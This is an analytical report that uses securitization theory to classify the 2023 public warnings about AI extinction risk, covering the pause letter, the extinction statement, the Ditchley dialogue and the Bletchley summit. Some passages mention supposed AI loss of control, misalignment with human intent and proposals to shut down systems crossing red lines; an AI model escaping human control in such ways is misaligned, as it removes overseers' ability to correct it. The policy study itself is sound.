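# Macrosecuritization, riskification or failed securitization: how to classify the AI risk warnings of 2023

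## The AI warnings of 2023 and how an issue becomes a security issue

In 2023 a number of AI researchers, the heads of several AI companies and a few governments warned publicly that artificial intelligence might endanger all of humanity. The idea was old, but for years it had circulated mainly among specialists and science fiction writers, and now prime ministers were discussing it. Securitization theory, a theory in international relations, describes how an issue comes to count as a matter of survival, so that people accept measures they would refuse in ordinary politics. It allows at least three descriptions of what happened in 2023, which differ on whether the warnings partly succeeded, turned into something milder or failed.

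### The year in order

The first big warning came in March, when the Future of Life Institute, an American non-profit, published an open letter asking for a six-month pause in training the most powerful AI systems. By late May, the British prime minister, Rishi Sunak, had met leaders of the AI industry to discuss existential risks (Hobson and Corry 2023, *Existential security*). On 25 May the *Guardian* reported that his office had acknowledged such a risk for the first time.

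On 30 May the Center for AI Safety, a non-profit in San Francisco, released a one-sentence statement ranking the risk of extinction from AI with pandemics and nuclear war. The center's *AI Extinction Statement Press Release* (2023) lists Geoffrey Hinton and Yoshua Bengio, the two most cited computer scientists, among the signatories, along with the chief executives of OpenAI, Google DeepMind and Anthropic, but Meta's leaders did not sign.

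The UN Security Council held its first formal debate on AI on 18 July, chaired by Britain. In September Ursula von der Leyen, the president of the European Commission, repeated the Center's phrase about extinction in a speech to the European Parliament. *AI going rogue?* (Bareis, Ackerl and Heil 2026) takes this as a sign that the catastrophic story was already shaping policy. President Biden signed an executive order on AI on 30 October. Two days later the British government opened a summit on AI safety at Bletchley Park, where 28 countries, including the United States and China, and the European Union signed a joint declaration. *From Abstract Threats to Institutional Realities* (Guo and Zhang 2026) argues that events like the summit strengthened the impression of a worldwide consensus on how to govern AI, but disputes that such a consensus exists.

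The summit took place little more than seven months after the letter, but the dates alone do not show that the warnings worked. The list mixes private appeals with a debate, a legal instrument and a diplomatic meeting. Whether together they amount to a new security issue depends on what makes something a security issue.

### How an issue becomes a security issue

The Copenhagen School, a group of scholars associated with a peace research institute in that city, developed securitization theory. The theory's standard statement is Buzan, Wæver and de Wilde's *Security* (1998). When the Cold War ended, security scholars disagreed about what their subject covered. Some wanted to limit it to armies and states, while others wanted to include the economy, the environment, identity and much else. The traditionalists objected that such a wide subject would lose its coherence. Buzan, Wæver and de Wilde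 took the wider view but added a restriction to answer this objection. They argued that security is a particular type of politics, and that an issue belongs to it because of how people treat it, whatever the topic.

The core of the idea dates from 1995, when Wæver's *Securitization and Desecuritization* described a security problem as something that can undercut a political order and thereby "alter the premises for all other questions". If the state falls, debates about its pension system no longer matter, so the security problem has to come first. Someone who speaks for the state and calls a development a security problem therefore claims a special right to use whatever means will stop it.

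E-IR's *Securitisation Theory*, a chapter from an open-access textbook for beginners, uses France in November 2015 as an example. On 13 November, attackers from the Islamic State group killed 130 people in and around Paris, and President François Hollande then addressed the country. In the theory's terms, Hollande was the *securitizing actor*, the person or body that makes a claim about survival and calls for exceptional action. His claim was the *securitizing move*. He presented an existential threat by saying that France was at war with an army of jihadists. He presented a point of no return by saying that the group threatened the whole world and had to be destroyed. He also offered a way out through border controls and a state of emergency. A claim like this counts as a securitizing move whether or not anyone accepts it.

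The *referent object* is whatever the actor presents as being in danger and needing protection. Hollande named the country and its people, and in a sense a way of life too, since he said the attackers had struck France for being a country of liberty. The referent object need not be a state, and E-IR's other examples include a group's identity and endangered species.

The *audience* is the people who must accept the move for it to succeed. Hollande's audience was parliament and, behind it, the public. Parliament voted within a week to extend the state of emergency by three months. *Extraordinary measures* are actions that people would not accept under the normal rules of politics. The main one in France was the state of emergency itself, which gave the security forces domestic powers that remained controversial.

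If the audience agrees about the threat and supports exceptional steps, the actor has securitized the issue. If the audience refuses, the actor has only made a securitizing move, and E-IR counts the securitization as failed. E-IR calls the French case a success largely because Hollande then increased air strikes in Syria and imposed the state of emergency at home. Acceptance and measures arrived together in France, so the case hides the difficulty of classifying events where only one occurs. A parliament may agree that something threatens survival and then pass nothing unusual, or a government may reach for unusual powers for its own reasons. Scholars who judge success by acceptance will classify such events differently from those who judge it by measures.

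The audience is not always the general public. Communist governments in Eastern Europe spent decades treating unwanted change as a security threat, which gave them a pretext for suppressing it, though they lacked popular legitimacy for most of that time. Wæver argues that this stopped working in 1989 because the regimes lost support within their own elites, and nobody at the centre was willing to issue the usual call to order in the final crisis. On this account, the audience that mattered was the ruling elite, so polls of ordinary citizens would have been a poor guide to when the strategy would fail.

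With AI, both the actor and the audience are harder to identify. Wæver held that only elites, speaking in an institutional voice, can declare something a matter of security. E-IR likewise classes academics, think tanks and non-governmental organisations as "functional actors", who help to shape the story but lack the power to lift an issue above politics. By that standard, neither the Future of Life Institute nor the Center for AI Safety could securitize anything, even with the signatures of many professors. *The Securitization of Artificial Intelligence* (Ulloa Ruiz and Bas Graells, 2025) reverses these roles. It treats the scientific and technical community as the securitizing actor, which uses its expertise to engage governments, the functional actors. This seems to fit 2023 better, since scientists clearly led the warnings. The drawback is that governments then become something close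 to an audience, so one has to look for their acceptance.

*High vs. Low AGI* (2025), a paper on the geopolitics of advanced AI, suggests that the audience might also include publics, legislatures or "relevant stakeholders", a list that covers almost everyone. Stritzel (2007) had already criticized the Copenhagen School's attempts to build a full theory from the speech, the speaker and the audience as often too vague. Because the theory does not specify the audience, anyone who wants to say that the warnings of 2023 succeeded or failed has to specify it first.

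### The threat and its reception

Wæver borrowed the idea of a speech act from the philosophy of language. A speech act is an utterance that performs an action, such as making a promise or naming a ship. People don't judge the naming of a ship by whether it is accurate. Wæver treated security the same way, writing that it does not interest him "as a sign that refers to something more real".

Securitization theory does not deny that dangers exist. E-IR notes that a scholar who studies how French leaders securitized the Islamic State group does not doubt that the group existed or that it carried out attacks. The theory claims only that the size of a danger does not explain the response to it. *Against Aschenbrenner*, a forum post that applies the theory to AI, illustrates this with a hypothetical case. Country A builds a coal power plant near its border, and the pollution kills ten people a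 year in country B. No one would expect B to bomb the plant. But if A fired a missile into B and killed five people, B might bomb the launch site, although the missile killed fewer people than the plant does every year. Something other than the death toll determines which of the two counts as an attack on the nation. The post also points out that governments locked people in their homes for months over COVID but have never done anything similar for many other diseases.

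Whether a danger is real and whether it is accepted as a security issue are therefore separate questions. In 2002 and 2003 the American and British governments persuaded their legislatures that Iraq's weapons of mass destruction called for war, but the weapons turned out not to exist. Environmental damage is the opposite case. Wæver accepted that it could be serious but argued against making it a security issue, because the word "security" evokes threat and defence and gives the state an important role in the response, which he did not think was always an improvement.

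For the same reason, classifying the 2023 warnings does not show whether they were true. Hinton and Bengio could have been right about the danger even if the relevant audiences rejected their warnings, and wrong even if every government had declared an emergency. Assessing the danger itself requires a different kind of evidence. Bareis and colleagues, for instance, reviewed 81 peer-reviewed papers on existential risk from AI and found many bold claims with little to substantiate them. A critic can use that finding to argue that people should not have believed the warnings, but it is not evidence about whether they did.

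The labels are also less loaded than they sound. Someone who shares Wæver's preference for desecuritization, the return of an issue to normal politics, might welcome a "failed securitization", even though the term suggests a defeat for safety. Other scholars object that if security is whatever people successfully treat as security, the theory leaves no room to ask which issues deserve that treatment. This is a fair objection to using the theory as a guide to policy, but it matters less when the theory is used to classify something that has already happened.

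### Three labels and ordinary politics

One reading of 2023 is that it was an incomplete *macrosecuritization*, in which speakers presented AI as a threat to humanity as a whole, above the level of any state, but won neither the agreement nor the exceptional action needed to complete it. Another is *riskification*, a term Olaf Corry introduced in a 2012 article on climate politics. On this reading, governments took up the subject but recast it as a set of conditions that could lead to harm, which they would govern through precaution and long-term management. A third is *failed securitization*, in which the audiences that needed to accept the warnings did not.

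All three have to be tested against a fourth possibility, *politicization*, in which AI became an ordinary policy issue, open to compromise and trade-offs. Governments hold summits and issue orders about many things that nobody regards as matters of survival, so the summits and orders on AI are as consistent with politicization as with the other three. Ulloa Ruiz and Bas Graells, working from an earlier framework, distinguish ways of talking about an issue by what each justifies. Talk of an existential threat justifies exceptional measures such as secrecy or unconstrained action. Talk of risk justifies precaution, including safety margins that weighing costs and benefits alone might not support. Ordinary political talk justifies trading one good against another.

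Each of the three labels requires different evidence. Macrosecuritization, even if incomplete, requires claims about human survival joined to a demand for extraordinary measures; general concern about AI is not enough. Riskification requires rules that are more cautious than normal policy would have produced. A failed securitization requires a real securitizing move that an identifiable audience rejected, so a regulatory proposal that lost a vote after the usual lobbying would count as ordinary politics.

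The politicization label sometimes fits. Of the 25 texts that Ulloa Ruiz and Bas Graells studied, two had no security language of either kind. In one of them, a statement from September 2024, the State Department named no enemy and nothing that needed protection.

### Who has applied these labels to AI

Ulloa Ruiz and Bas Graells, both from the Observatory of Global Catastrophic Risks, appear to have written the only long treatment that covers the AI warnings of 2023, and its scope is modest. They coded texts from American government bodies, technical organisations and experts, and the press, then sorted them by the kind of language they contained. They put the extinction statement in one class and Biden's executive order in another, but drew no overall conclusion about the year. They also use the term "risk-based securitization", which makes risk language a form of securitization, whereas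 other authors treat riskification as an alternative to it.

Other related works address different questions. Guo and Zhang compare policy texts from the United States, the European Union and China. They assume that all three have securitized AI and ask why their rules still differ so much. *High vs. Low AGI* is about rivalry between states and treats American visa limits on Chinese AI researchers as a successful securitization, with the nation as the object to be protected. Jinghan Zeng's 2021 article on the securitization of AI in China predates the warnings. Hobson and Corry wrote in mid-2023, and Corry originated the concept of riskification, but their short essay is about securing humanity against existential risks in general and mentions AI only in passing.

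The largest relevant study is Nathan Sears's doctoral dissertation on why states fail to act on threats to all of humanity. *Against Aschenbrenner* lists ten cases from the dissertation, including AI. But Sears defended it in October 2022, five months before the pause letter (Lecavalier and Stiles 2023), so any conclusions he reached about AI did not draw on the evidence of 2023.

No one seems to have argued at length that the warnings failed with their key audiences in securitization theory's sense, so that argument has to be built from the theory and the public record. The arguments for macrosecuritization and riskification can at least draw on Ulloa Ruiz and Bas Graells, who classify particular texts but do not extend those classifications to the whole year.

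## Macrosecuritization and what would make it incomplete

Most of the cases that the Copenhagen School first studied involve rival governments that call each other threats and find receptive audiences at home. Buzan and Wæver (2009), in *Macrosecuritisation and security constellations*, place such cases at the middle level of world politics, where states and similar groups become friends or enemies. They use the term macrosecuritization for what happens above that level, when people claim to protect something larger than any state. Calling the warnings of 2023 an incomplete case of macrosecuritization requires some idea of what a complete one looks like.

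### Above the level of the state

*Securing our Survival (SOS)* (Dalaqua, 2013), a study of the campaign to abolish nuclear weapons, quotes a definition in which a macrosecuritization speaks for a referent object above the middle level and belongs to a group of securitizations "which aim to incorporate and coordinate multiple lower level securitisations". A very large referent object is therefore not enough. Someone who says that an asteroid might kill us all has named one, but has not yet organised anyone else's fears around it.

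Vuori (2024), in *Chinese Macrosecuritization*, distinguishes vertical and horizontal links between the claims that a macrosecuritization organises. A vertical link gives a local problem worldwide importance, as when a government describes a rebellion at home as one front in a global struggle. A horizontal link carries alarm from one subject to another, such as from terrorism to migration, often without anyone arguing that the two belong together. A macrosecuritization may also rank the smaller claims, so that its own threat comes first and the others matter only as parts of it. Vuori treats ranking as optional, since some macrosecuritizations merely tie the claims together.

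Buzan and Wæver compare macrosecuritizations by the level of the referent object, by comprehensiveness (how many areas of life the claim reaches, from a single niche to nearly all of them), and by how much support the claim wins from the audiences that matter. As Dalaqua points out, they use support to judge how powerful a macrosecuritization is, not whether one exists. A claim about humanity with a small following can therefore already be a macrosecuritization, though a weak one. This makes "incomplete" an awkward word in their terms. They offer no firm test for when a macrosecuritization has taken hold, and would instead have the analyst look at its effects on other security claims.

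Buzan and Wæver do explain why claims about humanity tend to be weak. States and other political groups can easily present each other as threats. Buzan and Wæver also argue that it is hard to find an audience for referent objects at the level of the whole system. Unlike a nation or a civilisation, humanity has no rival of its own kind, and it has no parliament that could vote to defend it.

Vuori adds a legal difference. Most legal systems provide for national emergencies, so a government that declares one usually gains powers. Few such laws exist for global emergencies. When an international body declares a climate emergency, it acknowledges a serious threat, but the declaration gives officials no new powers.

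Speakers make up for this weakness by appealing to something universal, and Buzan and Wæver list four kinds of appeal. The first is inclusive and offers everyone a better way to live, as in Marxism and Christianity. The second is exclusive and claims superior rights for one group, as in Nazism. The third defends the existing international order, such as the sovereignty of states. The fourth is based on a physical threat to humanity or the planet, and would include the extinction warnings about AI.

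### The Cold War, the war on terror and the climate

The Cold War meets every condition. Each camp claimed to defend a way of life that it offered to all of humanity, and leaders on both sides presented other conflicts as part of that struggle. In Vuori's example, Indonesians already had a vocabulary for "bad elements" who endangered the social order, and under Suharto it easily came to include socialists. The struggle reached most sectors of politics and kept its audiences for decades. Buzan and Wæver describe its end as "a massive act of macrodesecuritisation".

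The Cold War is a poor model for a threat to humanity, though, because it did not need the great powers to agree about anything. It consisted of two rival macrosecuritizations in which each side presented the other as the danger, so it depended on the same enmity that makes the middle level so active. Its success shows how far a claim can spread when the threat is an enemy.

The war on terror met some of the conditions. The United States won wide participation from allies, competitors and even some enemies, and Vuori considers the securitizing moves themselves very successful. But the new threat did not always outrank older ones. In Indonesia after Suharto, it did not transform how people talked about security, even though its advocates drew on local traditions as before. The wars in Afghanistan and Iraq exposed the limits of American power, and revelations about torture and surveillance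 damaged the country's reputation with its allies. An audience may fully accept a securitizing move and still regret what follows, so a policy's results are poor evidence of whether the move succeeded.

Climate change has the right referent object, the whole planet. It also partly organises narrower security claims. Kristensen and Mortensgaard, in *Exploring the scales of climate change macrosecuritization through the Greenland ice sheet*, show that the planetary threat shapes how people see the ice sheet as a danger, both in Greenland and on distant coasts. But exceptional action is missing. Vuori reports that the language has become more apocalyptic while the proposed measures have mostly stayed within regular politics. Buzan and Wæver list climate change as a possible macrosecuritization, but Vuori says that for a long time it was better described as "macropoliticized", meaning a worldwide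 issue that governments still handle by ordinary means.

Buzan and Wæver's remaining case, the movement against nuclear weapons, is the closest to the AI warnings because its main speakers were also scientists and campaigners outside government. They call it a "durable and in some ways influential minority macrosecuritisation". States signed arms control agreements and a treaty against the spread of the bomb, but the movement never persuaded the states that had the bomb to give it up. Fear of nuclear weapons supported both disarmament and non-proliferation, and the great powers chose non-proliferation, which demanded less of them. Dalaqua notes that it also suited the two superpowers, which wanted to keep their military lead.

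### Sears's theory of failure

Nathan Sears's dissertation offers a theory of this kind of outcome. It starts from the premise that no world body has both the authority to declare a threat to humanity and the means to act on it, according to the abstract reprinted in the memorial post *Nathan A. Sears (1987-2023)*. The great powers therefore decide together what happens to a claim that humanity is under threat. The claim can succeed if they agree, but it fails if they are rivals.

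In Sears's account, whether states agree on macrosecuritization depends on which of two stories their leaders believe. In one, humanity is the referent object, the technology or environmental change is the threat, and the remedy is restraint by everyone. In the other, the nation is the referent object, another country is the threat, and the remedy is to stay ahead. Both stories can begin from the same facts. A person who accepts that a new weapon could destroy civilisation may conclude that nobody should build it, or that an enemy must not build it first. The second conclusion displaces the first because it turns the shared danger into a reason to compete. In Sears's summary, macrosecuritization fails when fear of "the Other" outweighs fear of the existential threat.

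Three factors influence which of the two stories prevails: how stable the distribution of power among states is, the strength and interests of the people inside each state who press one story or the other on its government, and what political leaders believe about the threat. Sears examined these factors in the cases of atomic energy from 1942 to 1946, the Biological Weapons Convention from 1968 to 1972, and artificial intelligence from 2014 onwards.

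Sears's definition of failure is much stricter than anything in Buzan and Wæver. A macrosecuritization fails when a credible speaker presents an existential threat to humanity and a way to survive it, but states do not respond strongly enough to reduce or remove the danger and keep humanity safe. Because the definition includes the outcome, the statement that failed macrosecuritizations leave humanity in danger is true by definition. The definition also leaves no room for an attempt that gets halfway, so Sears would call a failure what Buzan and Wæver would call weak.

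### The atomic plan of 1946

The attempt to put atomic energy under international control illustrates the theory. Scientists made the claim first. In 1944 the Danish physicist Niels Bohr urged Roosevelt and Churchill to raise the subject with the Soviet Union before the bomb existed. After Hiroshima many others took up the cause, and some wanted a world government.

States then adopted the claim. In November 1945 the leaders of the United States, Britain and Canada called for a United Nations commission on atomic energy. In January 1946 the General Assembly created one in its first resolution and asked it for proposals to eliminate atomic weapons. An American committee under Dean Acheson and David Lilienthal suggested that an international authority should own or control the world's uranium and every dangerous nuclear plant. This would have been an extraordinary measure, because it would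 have taken an entire industry out of the control of sovereign states.

Bernard Baruch presented a revised version to the commission on 14 June 1946, telling the delegates that they had to choose "between the quick and the dead". He wanted swift punishment for violators, with no veto to protect them, and the United States would give up its bombs only after the control system was working. Five days later Andrei Gromyko, for the Soviet Union, proposed banning and destroying the weapons first and discussing controls afterwards. Each side was asking the other to accept a period of weakness. In July, while the talks continued, the United States tested two atomic bombs at Bikini. The commission approved the American approach on 30 December by ten votes to none, with the Soviet Union and Poland abstaining. The plan could not work without Soviet consent, and in 1949 the Soviet Union tested its own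 bomb.

Sears's three conditions fit this history well. The war had just overturned the distribution of power, and the American monopoly was obviously temporary. Inside the United States, the scientists who wanted international control lost influence to people who saw the bomb as a national asset. *My new article on how x-risky technology gets locked in*, a summary of a journal article that builds on Sears, describes Truman as only half persuaded of the need for international control. Stalin seems never to have considered it.

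That last detail supports the claim that great powers must agree, because American enthusiasm alone could not have saved the plan. But it weakens another part of the theory, because if Stalin never took the idea seriously, the national story had hardly any competition in Moscow. The direction of cause is also uncertain, since rivalry helped to sink the plan and the quarrel over the plan made the rivalry worse.

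Uchaev and Kvartalnov (2024), in *Obstacles to Macrosecuritization of Global Threats*, argue that no attempt to macrosecuritize nuclear weapons or climate change has yet succeeded, and that existing studies struggle to explain why. They instead attribute the failures to a conflict between two views of time. Calling something an existential threat to humanity implies that humanity's time could run out, but the system of sovereign states encourages people to treat such dangers as compatible with humanity continuing indefinitely. If this explanation is right, agreement among the great powers would not be enough, because leaders could agree about the danger and still feel no need to act soon.

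Opinion surveys lend this some support. According to *My new article on how x-risky technology gets locked in*, many Americans and Russians have thought that nuclear war had a sizable chance of killing them, yet most did not name it among their country's biggest problems. They saw it as a worry for the distant future and thought they could do nothing about it. People can believe in a threat to their survival without giving it priority, and securitization requires both.

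### Four stages

The sequence of observable stages below shows how far an attempt at macrosecuritization has got. It is this report's own reconstruction, which combines Buzan and Wæver's conditions with Sears's emphasis on the great powers.

1. Someone with standing claims that a danger threatens the survival of humanity, and demands exceptional action.
2. States repeat the claim in their own name, including the demand.
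3. The great powers agree that the danger threatens them all and that dealing with it comes before their rivalry.
4. They adopt exceptional measures together, which limit their own freedom in ways that they would normally refuse.

The second and third stages are easy to confuse, because many states may repeat a claim while the few that matter most do not. In 1996, after the International Court of Justice had found an obligation to pursue disarmament, the UN General Assembly called on all states to begin negotiating a convention to prohibit nuclear weapons and provide for their elimination. Campaigners also drafted a model treaty. But the activists Dalaqua studied had already seen that none of the nuclear powers considered disarmament a real option. The campaign had stalled at the second stage, although a count of supporting states would have made it look close to success.

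Sears's work suggests which governments to watch on AI. The memorial post also reprints the abstract of a paper in which Sears defines a great power as a state whose own capabilities could destroy humanity through nuclear war, climate change or artificial intelligence. Only the United States, Russia and China met that definition. The definition is open to dispute, but it specifies which states belong in the third stage.

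The fourth stage also needs care, because a treaty may exist and still do little. The Biological Weapons Convention of 1972 banned an entire class of weapons but had no inspection system, and the Soviet Union went on to run a large secret weapons programme. The abstract describes Sears's three cases as "macrosecuritization (failure)", and the brackets suit the convention because the great powers had agreed on a measure that did not bind them.

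These stages let us distinguish incomplete attempts from failed ones, which neither theory does by itself. An attempt is incomplete if it has reached at least the second stage but not the fourth, and no party whose agreement it needs has refused. It has failed if such a party refuses, or if a great power responds to the claim by treating another country as the real threat. An attempt can therefore fail after reaching a later stage than a newer one that is still open. The atomic plan reached the second stage, and partly reached the third with the General Assembly's resolution of January 1946, but it failed because the United States and the Soviet Union rejected each other's terms. If no state takes up a claim, it remains a bare securitizing move, and whether that counts as a failure depends on who its audience was.

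An attempt at macrosecuritization is hard to classify when no government openly rejects it. Governments rarely announce a refusal. They continue to hold meetings, and the issue gradually becomes ordinary policy, as climate change did for many years. Neither theory includes a time limit after which a stalled attempt counts as failed rather than incomplete.

Delay can also limit what an attempt achieves. *Macrosecuritisation failure and technological lock-in* (2026), the journal article behind the summary, uses the history of nuclear weapons to examine how dangerous technologies become permanent. When the bomb was new, people disagreed about whether it endangered humanity. By the time most of them accepted the danger, armies and alliances had grown up around the weapons, and removing them had become very hard. If an attempt reaches the third stage twenty years late, the fourth may no longer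 be possible.

### Whose humanity?

Hobson and Corry question the impression given so far that a complete macrosecuritization is a good outcome if the danger is real. They credit Sears with bringing an explicit theory of security into the study of existential risk, where most writers had treated security as obviously desirable. But they object to extending that theory from the nation to the species as if nothing else would change.

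Hobson and Corry object partly to the word "humanity". People have often used it to exclude others, whom they classed with nature as "savages". Talk of one vulnerable humanity can also hide that some groups create most of the danger while others are more exposed to it. Hobson and Corry also object to applying modern security practices to the whole planet. These practices developed inside sovereign states, along with the idea that a sovereign may suspend the normal rules, and using them globally may produce something like a global state that nobody chose. Their example is the philosopher Nick Bostrom's "vulnerable world hypothesis", which in their reading leads to surveillance and pre-emptive policing of the entire planet. They fear that security for humanity would in practice serve "a hegemonic set of interests posing as humanity".

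The war on terror makes this fear reasonable. Vuori observes that it is often unclear who is behind a macrosecuritization, which gives moral weight to what may be one party's interests. He adds that a state that makes one is also seeking a leading position. Other governments then have to choose a side, and either choice has drawbacks.

Sears's framework can answer some of this. Sears (2020), in an article also called *Existential security*, proposed to protect humanity through mutual restraint and resilience, with both states and global institutions as the main actors. A power that wanted to police the others would not be practising mutual restraint. Sears's later theory of failure supports this, since no single country can complete a macrosecuritization if all the great powers have to agree. Sears also argued that the national security frame can make existential threats worse, so keeping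 security national is hardly a safe alternative. *Addressing humanity's failure to establish existential security* (Lewis-Jones, 2025) applies this argument to nuclear weapons and calls for better relations among the great powers and a move towards "common security". It also notes that national and existential security are often intertwined, because a nuclear catastrophe would destroy nations too, which makes Sears's contrast between the two less sharp.

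The answer works against a single hegemon, but less well against a small group of powerful states. Three great powers could agree to restrain everyone else. The Nuclear Non-Proliferation Treaty already partly follows this pattern, since it forbids most countries to acquire the nuclear weapons that five were allowed to keep for the time being. Sears requires the strongest states to consent but gives the others no comparable say, so Hobson and Corry's question about who defines humanity remains open.

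Their criticism also affects how to read evidence at the second stage. A government that warns of a danger to humanity may mean it, or may be looking for a respectable way to hold back its competitors. Its words will often be the same in both cases, so a better sign is whether it proposes limits on its own laboratories and armed forces, and whether it would accept those limits if a rival had written them.

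## The argument that 2023 was an incomplete macrosecuritization

Reconstructed from the theory, the case for calling 2023 an incomplete macrosecuritization has five premises:

1. Scientists and company heads presented humanity as the thing in danger.
2. They described the danger as extinction.
3. They asked the whole world to make it a priority.
4. Governments took up part of this claim.
5. Governments did not adopt joint exceptional measures in response.

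2023 was therefore an unfinished attempt at macrosecuritization. This conclusion also assumes that no government whose consent mattered had rejected the claim.

There is evidence for all five premises, but it comes from different people and texts, which makes the argument weaker than it looks as a list.

### The warnings themselves

*Pause Giant AI Experiments* (2023), the Future of Life Institute's open letter of 22 March, made the most drastic demand of the year. Its signatories called on all AI laboratories to stop training systems more powerful than GPT-4, then OpenAI's newest model, for at least six months. They wanted the pause to be public and verifiable and to include every important developer. If the companies could not arrange this quickly, they wanted governments to impose a moratorium. More than 27,000 people had signed by early May.

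The letter is much vaguer about the danger. The signatories wrote of "profound risks to society and humanity" and then asked questions about propaganda, the loss of fulfilling jobs, nonhuman minds that might replace us, and losing control of civilization. The word "extinction" does not appear, and "existential risk" appears only in the titles of works in the notes and in the names of institutes where some signatories worked.

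It is debatable whether a six-month halt is an extraordinary measure. The signatories cited precedents, since societies had already held back from human cloning and from altering inherited human genes. They also did not want to stop AI research in general, and many of their longer-term proposals, such as new regulators, audits and liability for harm, are ordinary regulation. The fallback, a government moratorium, is a better candidate for an extraordinary measure than the voluntary pause, because it would order companies to stop work on a legal product before anyone had shown that it caused a disaster, which most legislatures resist doing in normal times.

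The extinction statement of 30 May, by contrast, names the worst possible outcome but proposes no measure. In a single sentence of 22 words, the signatories asked only that reducing the risk should be "a global priority" alongside pandemics and nuclear war. The sentence does not contain the word "humanity", but it clearly refers to human extinction.

The word "alongside" makes the claim more modest than it first appears, because the signatories asked for AI to be placed next to pandemics and nuclear war, not above every other danger. Governments handle those two dangers in very different ways. They try to prevent nuclear war with armies, secrecy and treaties, while much of their work on pandemics consists of laboratories, vaccines and health budgets. The statement will therefore sound like a call for exceptional action to a reader who thinks of nuclear war, but perhaps not to one who thinks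 of health budgets.

Dan Hendrycks, the director of the Center for AI Safety, was a little more specific in its press release, where he called for guardrails, new institutions and as much effort as the world had devoted to the risk of nuclear war. The release also mentioned that J. Robert Oppenheimer, who led the laboratory that built the first atomic bomb, later called for international coordination. But it contained no proposal resembling the atomic plan of 1946.

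This vagueness probably helped the statement gain signatures, because people could sign it without endorsing any particular measure. In its short preamble, quoted in DW's *Top AI executives warn of 'risk of extinction'* (2023), the organisers said they wanted to "open up discussion" because people found it hard to voice concern about the most severe risks. Sam Altman of OpenAI, Demis Hassabis of Google DeepMind and Dario Amodei of Anthropic all signed it, but none of them appears among the prominent signatories of the pause letter, which would have obliged them to pause some of their work.

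It is unclear whether a call for priority is enough to support the third premise. Lazar, Howard and Narayanan (2023), who questioned whether extinction from AI deserved this rank, took "global priority" to mean one of the most important and urgent problems humanity faces. Ulloa Ruiz and Bas Graells also read the statement strongly. They class it as threat-based macrosecuritization because it names extinction, calls for urgent action and goes beyond conventional risk management. The statement does name extinction, but it sets no deadline and suggests no action, so readers have to infer the urgency and the exceptional response from the comparison with nuclear war.

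The statement from the first International Dialogue on AI Safety fits the premises best, although it is the least famous of the texts. A small group of scientists from China and Western countries met for the dialogue in October 2023 at Ditchley Park, near Oxford. According to *Leading Scientists Call for Global Action at International Dialogue on AI Safety* (2023), an account by one of the organisers, they hoped to prevent worst-case outcomes, including human extinction. The Center for Human-Compatible AI's *Prominent AI Scientists from China and the West Propose Joint Strategy* (2023) reproduces their statement, which came out on 31 October, the day before the Bletchley summit.

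The scientists wrote that AI may pose "an existential risk to humanity in the coming decades". The Chinese version is blunter, with "will" in place of "may" and "all of humanity" in place of "humanity". The scientists recommended that governments require every model above a certain level of capability to be registered, including open-source copies. They also wanted red lines, with operators required to immediately shut down any AI system that crossed one, along with all its copies. Developers of the most advanced models would have to convince regulators during training that their systems would not cross these lines.

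Ulloa Ruiz and Bas Graells class the Dialogues' statements as risk-based macrosecuritization because the scientists wanted governments to absorb AI into their normal agendas and did not invoke extraordinary measures. This is hard to reconcile with their argument elsewhere in the article that a system in which governments register, monitor and control all AI above a certain capability would probably need securitization first. The Ditchley scientists asked for most of such a system, so by Ulloa Ruiz and Bas Graells's own reasoning, normal politics would be unlikely to deliver what the scientists wanted.

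So one text from 2023 satisfies the first three premises on its own. For the two famous texts, the argument has to combine the danger described in one with the demand made in the other. That is fair to Yoshua Bengio and Stuart Russell, a computer scientist at Berkeley, who both signed all three texts, but not to Altman, Hassabis and Amodei. The coalition that impressed politicians in May had agreed that there was a danger, but not on what to do about it.

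### What governments repeated

Some officials were talking about the risk of extinction before the extinction statement was published. Lazar and colleagues noted in their reply to it that Downing Street had already invoked this risk and that a White House strategy document had mentioned it. The statement therefore cannot explain all of the official interest, though it gave politicians a convenient sentence to quote.

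On 13 September von der Leyen (2023) quoted that sentence in full in her annual speech to the European Parliament. She credited it to hundreds of leading developers, academics and experts, and warned that the time to guide AI responsibly was running short. This part of the speech alone could have led listeners to expect a drastic proposal.

After quoting a warning about extinction, von der Leyen made three proposals. Europe should finish its AI Act, which she praised as a "pro-innovation" law. The world should set up an expert panel on AI like the IPCC, which assesses climate science for governments. And the European Union would open its supercomputers to start-ups so that they could train their models. The signatories of the pause letter had asked for less training of the most powerful systems. The two positions do not strictly conflict, since a start-up's model might be far weaker than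 GPT-4, but nobody who thought survival was at stake would have made computing power for start-ups one of their main proposals.

The AI Act is poor evidence for Bareis and colleagues' view that the catastrophic story was already shaping policy, because von der Leyen had promised a law on AI before she took office in 2019, and the Commission had published its proposal in 2021. The panel of experts is better evidence, but a panel is a modest response to the threat of human extinction. Von der Leyen had also made a competing claim about security earlier in the speech. She called preserving Europe's edge in critical technologies "an economic and national security imperative", and included AI among the technologies that needed European money.

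She repeated the original demand if it was for priority, but dropped it if it was for a halt. The extinction statement she endorsed demanded only that the risk be made a priority, so a politician could adopt all of it without changing policy.

The Bletchley summit matters more to the argument because the United States and China both attended and endorsed *The Bletchley Declaration by Countries Attending the AI Safety Summit* (UK government, 2023). Russia, the third great power by Sears's definition, did not endorse it. Rishi Sunak, the host, had spoken of extinction in a speech the week before, so the diplomats who negotiated the text knew the strong version of the claim.

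In the Bletchley Declaration, governments chose weaker wording than the warnings had used. The declaration opens with the enormous opportunities of AI and comes closest to the warnings in its fourth paragraph, where the governments acknowledge a potential for "serious, even catastrophic, harm" from the most capable models, which could be deliberate or accidental. They single out cybersecurity and biotechnology, and also mention problems of control "relating to alignment with human intent", meaning AI that does not do what people want. The words "extinction", "existential" and "humanity" do not appear. A catastrophe can kill a great many people without putting humanity at risk of dying out, so the declaration describes a lesser danger as well as using milder language.

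The commitments are weaker still. The governments agreed to build a shared scientific understanding of the risks and to develop their "respective risk-based policies", while accepting that national approaches might differ. They encouraged developers to be open about their plans for measuring and reducing dangerous capabilities, and recognised the importance of proportionate, pro-innovation regulation. They also planned to meet again in 2024, but none promised to limit its own laboratories or armed forces.

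At the summit, all the countries present, including China, also backed an international report on the most advanced AI, which Britain asked Bengio to lead (UK government, *“State of the Science” Report to Understand Capabilities and Risks*, 2023). A smaller group agreed to work with the leading companies on testing models. *Safety Testing* (UK government, 2023) lists the United States, Britain, the European Union and eight other countries in this group, but not China. Of these two measures, the two largest AI powers therefore shared only the report, and the testing, which applied directly to the companies' products, was a project among allies.

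Bletchley was more than an ordinary technology conference, and the scientists had at least set its agenda. It concentrated on advanced capabilities and extreme risks. RUSI's *What Comes After the Paris AI Summit?*, a commentary from a British defence think tank, points out that other international bodies were already dealing with the wider social issues around AI. It was also unusual for governments to invite their main rival to discuss a catastrophe that had not happened.

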